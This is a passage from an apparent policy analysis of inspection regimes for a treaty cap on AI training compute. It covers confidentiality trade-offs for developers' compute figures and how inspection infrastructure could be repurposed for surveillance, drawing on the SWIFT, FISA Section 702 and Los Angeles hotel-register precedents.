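*TranScope* (2026) tested whether hardware readings can show if a particular text was in a model's training data. On an Intel server processor, a classifier using only the processor's activity counters distinguished movie reviews the model had trained on from random sequences, in most cases with more than 90 percent accuracy. Power readings also differed, by 2.6 percent on a very small model and 4.5 percent on a larger one, even with Intel's secure enclave switched on. The classifier may partly have learned to tell reviews from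 random text, whether or not the model had trained on them, and the models were tiny by current standards.

If the result holds for large models, detailed readings could help a competitor or a copyright owner find out which datasets a developer used. The coarse sensors suggested earlier would protect customers from this, because they can't record such detail.

### How secret the figures are now

Competitors already know a lot about a developer's overall scale. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* discloses how the company divides its compute. But none of this reveals the size of a particular run. The $58 million run in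 the example would be about 0.6 percent of Anthropic's spending for the quarter.

Outside groups publish estimates of how much compute developers use to train their models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that these estimates had typically been too high for his company's models. If so, competitors would learn something new from an accurate figure obtained in an inspection. They would learn even more once the model was on sale, because they could test its abilities and work out how efficiently the developer had trained it.

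Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that disclosure has competitive drawbacks but thought the issue had become too important for continued secrecy, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese news report. He said Anthropic doesn't know its rivals' figures but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar trade-off in publishing OpenAI's chart. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand".

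So developers are sometimes willing to disclose these figures. They may object less to disclosure than to someone else choosing which figures to release and when.

### Reporting under existing rules

The EU's AI Act already entitles regulators to most of the facts in the worked example. Providers of general-purpose models, except some open-source ones, must keep technical documentation that includes the number of parameters, the operations used in training and the training time, and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. A provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the example run would reach.

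The EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and to request only what they strictly need. Companies that build products on a model get a separate set of documents, and the public gets a summary of the training data but not the amount of computation used in training. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

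In September 2024, the US export-control agency, BIS, proposed a narrower scheme that would have required quarterly reports from companies planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations within six months. The proposal would also have covered well-connected clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The 20,000 chips in the example reach only 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so neither threshold would have applied to them.

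BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law under which officials who deliberately disclose confidential business information can go to prison for up to a year. Some industry groups objected that the government was stretching a law meant for defense supplies. BIS asked for advice on how to collect and store the answers. BIS had not finalized the rule when the January 2025 order revoked the executive order behind it.

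A private arrangement has since gone further than either scheme. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff working at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks in 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data that included training compute, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published results, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the deletions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

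METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the missing evidence. A treaty inspectorate could use a similar rule for its public reports. But METR doesn't compete with Anthropic, whereas a treaty might give the unedited evidence to a rival government.

### What inspectors lose with each remedy

| Remedy | What a competitor could still learn | What inspectors would lose |
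|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail answers | Which side of the cap a model is on | How close it is to the cap |
| Tenfold bands | The model's size to within a factor of about three | The ability to add up linked runs |
| Delay | The developer's past scale and strategy | Time to stop a violation |
| Pooled totals | The combined scale of several customers | Which model or customer exceeded the cap |
| Reading on site only | Whatever an inspector remembers | Help from analysts elsewhere, and easy comparison between sites |
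| Penalties for leaks | Everything, if someone leaks it | Nothing directly, though qualified staff may be harder to hire |

Competitors learn more from a training run passing a compute check when the cap is low. If a model is trained on 20 tokens per weight, they can infer from a pass under a cap of 10²⁶ operations that it has at most about 910 billion weights. Under a cap of 10²⁴, the limit is about 91 billion.

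Pass-or-fail answers can also mislead when the true figure is close to the limit. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The report's private version had a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. An inspectorate that received only a pass here would not know to check again soon. It could ask for a third answer, "close to the limit", but competitors would want to know that too.

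Reporting operations in bands doesn't hide a model's size very well, because the estimated size grows only with the square root of the number of operations. A run of between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations implies about 290 to 910 billion weights, assuming 20 training tokens per weight. But the uncertainty adds up for inspectors when a model goes through several linked runs. Five runs of between 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations each could total anywhere from 5 × 10²³ to 5 × 10²⁴, so inspectors couldn't tell whether the model complied with a cap of 10²⁴. Checking the cap therefore requires exact figures, even if only a sealed machine adds them up.

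The 20,000 chips in the example would pass 10²⁴ operations in about 35 hours and 10²⁶ in about 145 days. If inspectors received all their data six months late, they would be too late to stop a run from passing either cap. A sealed machine could check the current records and raise an alarm immediately, and inspectors could see the details later. The operator would commit to its records every day so that it couldn't rewrite them during the delay. The delay should probably start when the model is released or cancelled instead of when training ends, because competitors can compare the model's compute with its abilities once it is released.

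Pooling customers' totals does little to hide each one's usage when there are only a few large customers. Suppose two developers share a site and its published total is 9 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer that used 5 × 10²⁵ can subtract that from the total and learn that its competitor used 4 × 10²⁵. With three developers, two could combine their figures to find the third's. Pooled totals would suit public statistics on hundreds of small customers, but inspectors can't use them to enforce a limit on each model.

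If inspectors could read the records only on site, they couldn't take away a minute-by-minute history of a run, but they could still remember that it used 20,000 chips for 60 days. Penalties for leaks would also be hard to apply, because someone who leaked a model's size could present it as an outside estimate. The inspectorate could trace leaks by rounding the figure differently in each member's copy, but members who compared their copies would get a more exact figure.

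It would be sensible to keep exact records in the data center, have machines check them immediately, and send inspectors only a pass or fail. The inspectorate could later publish broad ranges rather than exact figures. Inspectors would need to see the records after a failure, so developers would still depend on the rules for these fewer cases.

### When the competitor is a state

A government has uses for metadata that a company doesn't. If it knew which building held the largest training run and when the run would finish, its hackers would know where and when to look for a valuable set of weights. It could also use the metadata to decide how many chips to buy or which exports to restrict. Fines and contracts would hardly deter it from passing information to its own companies.

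Baker and colleagues warn that checks without enough restraint could compromise sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralize information and power. Heim and colleagues add that oversight could affect US cloud companies' ability to sell abroad, including to foreign governments. A ministry might choose another supplier if it thought the US government would see when the ministry trained a model and how large the model was.

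The treaty is meant to reveal some information to rival states, since each wants evidence that the other is staying under the cap. Neither needs to know how much the other's developers can achieve with a given amount of compute. That knowledge would help a state that was behind catch up, and could help one that wanted to cheat. Inspectors should therefore avoid pairing exact compute figures with the models' names or test scores.

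This is easier if the officials who receive the results never handle the underlying records. The third-country inspectors suggested earlier for reading code could also investigate these failures, although they might come from a country with its own AI companies.

### Inspectors who later work for competitors

An inspector who visits several developers could learn things that none of their employees know, such as which developer gets the most from its chips and which is moving fastest into reinforcement learning. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. If other developers do the same, some evaluators may see inside more than one company before taking a job at another.

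A secrecy agreement forbids inspectors from repeating figures, but they can hardly avoid using what they know. For example, someone who has seen a competitor's approach fail may advise a new employer not to try it, without saying why. A paid waiting period before inspectors join a developer would probably help more. Run sizes and dates lose value quickly as new models replace old ones, so a year might be long enough for those, but lessons about strategy could stay useful longer.

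The inspectorate could also limit what each inspector sees. One could count chips while another reviewed failed checks at a different company, with customer numbers in place of names. Inspectors who had recently worked for a developer should not handle its competitors' records, since they might go back. But an inspector who sees only one company's records can't notice that two companies are sharing a training run. Software would have to check for such links, or a few senior inspectors would need to see everything and accept the longest waiting periods.

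## How inspection could become general surveillance of computation

Governments could also repurpose an inspection system to watch what people do with AI. Gloria Z, who studies inspection, writes that losing personal privacy for the sake of AI governance, or under its guise, should count among the worst ways such a project could fail.

The argument has four premises:

1. Checking a compute cap requires standing access to computers that many customers share.
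2. The access captures or preserves more than the cap requires.
3. Governments can change its purpose with new software or a new law.
4. The people who control it have reasons to change it.

If all four hold, inspection will probably spread to other purposes unless there are safeguards that those people can't easily remove.

### What each method leaves behind

The first premise is largely true. The 10,000-chip data center from the earlier example could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about three days, so inspectors who came once a year would miss it. But a sensor that reports only "training" or "inference" gives inspectors a very different kind of access than a copy of every prompt would.

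The second premise depends on the method.

| Method | What builds up over time | What a government would have to do to use it for surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse power sensors | Labels and times for each chip | Install much more detailed sensors |
| Chip-hours under customer numbers | Each customer's use of computing | Obtain the registrar's list of names |
| Approved programs with attestation | Short summaries of each run | Approve a version that also saves prompts |
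| Network taps, an archive and a sealed room | Every prompt and answer, in the operator's storage | Load a new screening program, or order the operator to open the archive |

The first three methods preserve roughly the evidence a cap requires, while the last preserves far more. Cankaya chose this breadth deliberately because rules may change. The draft calls for evidence detailed enough to check many possible rules, and for screening that inspectors can reprogram without new hardware. Cankaya writes that with a record of every forward pass, one can in principle "screen for any governance objective". Inspectors may therefore judge customers' records under rules written after the records were made.

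### A change of purpose, step by step

Suppose that five years into a treaty, both governments agree to look for people planning terrorist attacks. Programmers write a classifier, and both governments sign it. The sealed room runs it like any other screening program, without new cables or replacement devices. The operator supplies archived records, and the room releases the fingerprints of those the classifier flags. The operator can match each fingerprint to an account, and the host state's police can ask for the name.

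Random sampling would be a poor way to watch individuals. Someone who sent 20 prompts a day to a site where inspectors opened one record in 33,000 would have about a 20 percent chance of having any prompt opened in a year. The governments would therefore want to screen everything. Rerunning a billion requests a day would take about 40,000 chips, but the governments could search for words or names without rerunning anything. A billion records of about 40 kilobytes each come to about 40 terabytes, which a few ordinary servers could search in a day.

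The inspectorate could not carry out general surveillance alone, because the operator would notice it asking for every record. But the host state could order the operator to open the archive under national law, without involving the inspectorate. Cankaya's worst case is a government and all its companies working together to hide violations from a foreign rival, so the design treats them as one party and protects that party's secrets from the rival. It does not protect customers from their own government.

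The third premise therefore holds for the archive and the sealed room, but less so for a sensor that physically can't record prompts. The fourth premise is about how governments behave, and the best evidence for it comes from outside AI.

### SWIFT's payment records

SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries payment instructions between banks. In the early 2000s it kept each message for 124 days in case of lost data or disputes between banks, with one copy in Europe and another in the United States. Soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury began using administrative subpoenas, which don't need a judge's approval, to obtain large batches of messages from the American copy. It searched them for payments linked to terrorism. The public learned about the program from newspapers in June 2006.

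Most of the safeguards came after that. At the end of 2009, SWIFT stopped storing messages between European banks in the United States, so the Treasury needed the European Union's agreement to keep receiving them. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010 and accepted a second in July. Under the second, the EU's police agency, Europol, checks each request for data. Every search must start from existing evidence of a link to terrorism, and overseers, including one appointed by the EU, can block searches. The Treasury must delete data within five years unless it has extracted them in a search. The checks did not work well at first. In 2011, Europol's supervisory body reported that Europol had approved requests too vague to assess.

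The case shows that a government can secretly use a business archive as an intelligence source for years without a new law or new equipment. It also shows that outsiders can win limits later if they have leverage, which here came from the Parliament's power to refuse its consent and SWIFT's ability to move the data.

The SWIFT case resembles the operator's archive of prompts more than the inspectorate's own records, because SWIFT had readable messages to hand over, while an inspectorate would hold only fingerprints.

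### Section 702 and the unnamed company

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, let agencies compel American companies to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approved the procedures for up to a year at a time, but not the individual targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The program had about 350,000 targets in 2025.

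One company argued that it was not the kind of provider the law covered, and it won in that court and on appeal. The government has not named the company, but the EFF, a digital rights group, cites a New York Times report that it was a data center. The law firm ZwillGen writes that the rulings appear to have excluded companies that have access to the equipment carrying communications but no direct access to the communications.

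In April 2024, Congress extended the law to any service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to transmit or store communications. It exempted homes, public accommodations, community facilities and restaurants. It also allowed agencies to collect information about the international drug trade.

Supporters described the extension as small, and the Office of the Attorney General (2024) called it a technical amendment. The Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024) sets out the Senate Intelligence Committee's understanding that the government would use the new wording only for the type of company in the court case, of which there were very few. The Justice Department promised Congress a classified list of these companies and a report every six months.

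The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group and an opponent of the wording, says the administration deliberately chose broad language to hide that it was targeting data centers. Goitein (2026) testified in January that the government could now compel help from "a dizzying range" of companies and organizations. The committee had said it would work to write the narrower meaning into a later law. But in June, the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) still listed a narrower definition as an option for Congress.

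Section 702 of FISA expired on June 12, 2026, but collection has continued. The FISA court had reportedly approved another year of it in March, and existing orders remain valid until they run out. Companies must still comply, or the court can hold them in contempt. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the end date of the court's approval as March 17, 2027. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. As of November 18, Congress had not decided whether to renew Section 702 (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

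This is the most direct precedent for data centers. A court enforced the limits of a surveillance law, and the legislature then changed them. An operator required to keep every prompt for inspectors would have more to hand over under a similar order than it does now.

But Section 702 was an intelligence program from the start, so it is weak evidence of whether officials would divert a system built for arms control. Congress and the agencies have also narrowed parts of it. The 2024 law banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target. The FBI's reported searches for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, although Goitein notes that the FBI failed to track all of its searches.

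### Hotel registers in Los Angeles

Los Angeles required hotels to record details such as guests' names, addresses and vehicles, keep the records for 90 days, and show them to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (June 2015), the US Supreme Court struck down the duty to show the records, by five votes to four, because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment. The duty to keep the records, which the owners had not challenged, survived.

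An American data-center operator could use this ruling to seek a similar review before opening its records to inspectors. The Court noted that police could guard a hotel register while its owner waited for a hearing. In a data center, commitments would let inspectors detect any change made to the records during the wait, so the delay would matter little unless a prohibited run was still under way. Separate hearings for 30,000 records a day would be impossible, so a judge would probably have to approve the sampling procedure as a whole, much as the surveillance court does under Section 702.

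The ruling protects the hotel owner's right to object, not the guest's, so a data center's customers might gain nothing from it. The Court also allows inspections without such a review in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun dealing, and a government could argue that AI data centers are another. Operators outside the United States would have to rely on their own countries' courts for protection.

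### The case that inspection can protect privacy

Supporters of inspection can answer that very few customers train large models, so a scope as narrow as the one Baker and colleagues chose would leave out nearly everyone who rents computing power.

Gloria Z argues that societies can both protect privacy and prevent misuse, since auditors can check the filtering program instead of reading the chats. Users could prove that they are old enough or have permission without giving their names. When a filter flags a message, a second protected program could decide what to do about it, so no employee has to read it.

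Gloria Z adds that auditors could use the same method to verify that a government isn't misusing AI for surveillance. This would be a valuable check on governments, but it would cover only the machines a government agreed to open to auditors, and surveillance doesn't require many machines. A model with 7 billion weights performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations to read a message of 100 tokens. At 40 percent utilization, about 40 of the example chips could read a billion such messages a day. Three clusters of 16 H100s would be enough, and each would be small enough to stay undeclared under the MIRI draft treaty.

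A government that wants to read people's messages is therefore more likely to lack access to the messages than the chips to process them. An archive of prompts would help such a government, but attested programs that never save prompts would not.

### Falling thresholds and copied equipment

Critics can reply that thresholds tend to fall. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today will take 10²² in a little over four years. To keep restricting such models, governments would have to lower the cap a hundredfold. If they lowered the exemption for small runs by the same factor, it would shrink from about 7,000 chip-hours to 70. An eight-chip server uses that many in nine hours, so inspections would extend to students' projects.

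Even a fixed computation threshold covers more people as computing gets cheaper. The $10,000 threshold above which US banks report cash transactions was set in the 1970s and stayed the same for half a century, so inflation pushed many ordinary transactions above it.

Compute thresholds have not followed this pattern so far. In 2025 the United States dropped its reporting rule for runs above 10²⁶ operations without having lowered the threshold. But the pressure to lower thresholds would come from enforcing a cap while algorithms improve, and no government has tried that yet.

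Critics also worry that authoritarian governments would copy the equipment but leave out the parts that protect customers. The splitters and duplicate computers in Cankaya's design stop two governments that distrust each other from cheating, so a government watching its own citizens would need only the taps, the archive and a screening program.

Much of this technology is already on sale. Cankaya points out that companies use similar taps to carry out lawful wiretaps, and that one supplier's probe is installed at about 100 US service providers. A determined government could therefore get taps without a treaty, but a treaty might give it tested software for reconstructing AI conversations from network traffic, trained staff, and a respectable reason to put taps on every data center's cables. That reason could matter most in countries where companies or courts now resist demands for taps.

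The surveillance argument is strong against a design that archives every prompt and much weaker against one that keeps only labels and totals. Drafters who want the archive would need to know how long its safeguards could last.

### Who could remove each safeguard

A tap with fixed circuits is hard to repurpose. Nobody could reprogram Cankaya's simplest version to look for certain words. Someone would have to replace it, which both sides' guards should notice. But the two governments could agree to replace it, or the host state could install a second tap of its own. The computers in the sealed room don't have this protection because they have to be programmable.

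Simple hardware could enforce joint approval in the room by blocking any screening program that both sides hadn't signed, so neither could add a new purpose alone. But the two sides could agree to remove this safeguard, and might do so in a deal that lets each screen its own population. Also requiring a signature from a body that represents customers would help until the governments amended the treaty to drop that requirement. A better protection might be to build the room's exit so that it can release only the one verdict per batch suggested earlier. A new program then couldn't single anyone out unless the governments also replaced that hardware.

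If the operator deletes records after seven days and no one has kept a copy, no later government can search them. Deletion is the only safeguard here that nobody can reverse for past records, but a legislature or court could suspend it for future ones. In May 2025, the federal court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and the duty lasted until September. Such a duty can arise even if nobody intends surveillance. Governments also sometimes relax these requirements. A US policy that required some federal agencies to keep full copies of their network traffic for 72 hours ended in May 2026.

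An expiry date for the inspection law itself would be less reliable. When Section 702 expired, collection remained authorized for another nine months. According to the Congressional Research Service, two senators had also urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

Public code would let customers see a change of purpose before it took effect. Gloria Z's ideal is that anyone can check every part of the system from public information. The inspectorate could remove this safeguard by classifying its screening programs, and could plausibly justify doing so because a cheater who can read a program can test disguises against it. A program that only adds up operations needs less secrecy, so public code suits a compute cap better than a ban on particular uses. Public code would also save some work for a government that wanted to copy the system.

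Customers could also get a notice whenever someone opened their records. The operator knows which records it supplies, so it could send the notices after a short delay. The medical software firm in the earlier example would expect about 11 a year, and a jump to thousands would suggest that the purpose had changed. But national law could forbid the operator to notify customers. Section 702 orders, for example, are classified. Two senators asked in the spring of 2026 for the March order to be released within 15 days, but it was still unpublished in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

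Independent courts could decide whether a new purpose is lawful and hear customers' complaints. The unnamed company's case shows that even a secret court may rule against the government, and that a legislature can then change the law. In some host states, the government controls the courts. A treaty could create its own tribunal, which no single legislature could overrule, but a state could ignore its decisions or leave the treaty. Foreign customers would often have the least protection. For example, the warrant requirement that privacy groups want for Section 702 searches would cover only Americans' communications.

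The treaty could also forbid inspectors and operators to share anything from the archive with police, but such limits tend to have exceptions. Section 702 barred the FBI from searching for Americans' communications solely to investigate crimes, "except in limited circumstances", as the Congressional Research Service put it. After a serious attack, the police would want to know what the suspect had asked an AI system, and the operator might still have a record of it. The host state's legislature could quickly add an exception, and a foreign inspectorate would have little reason to object. Courts could refuse to admit evidence from the archive. That would make the archive less useful to police but not to intelligence agencies, which often don't plan to put anyone on trial.
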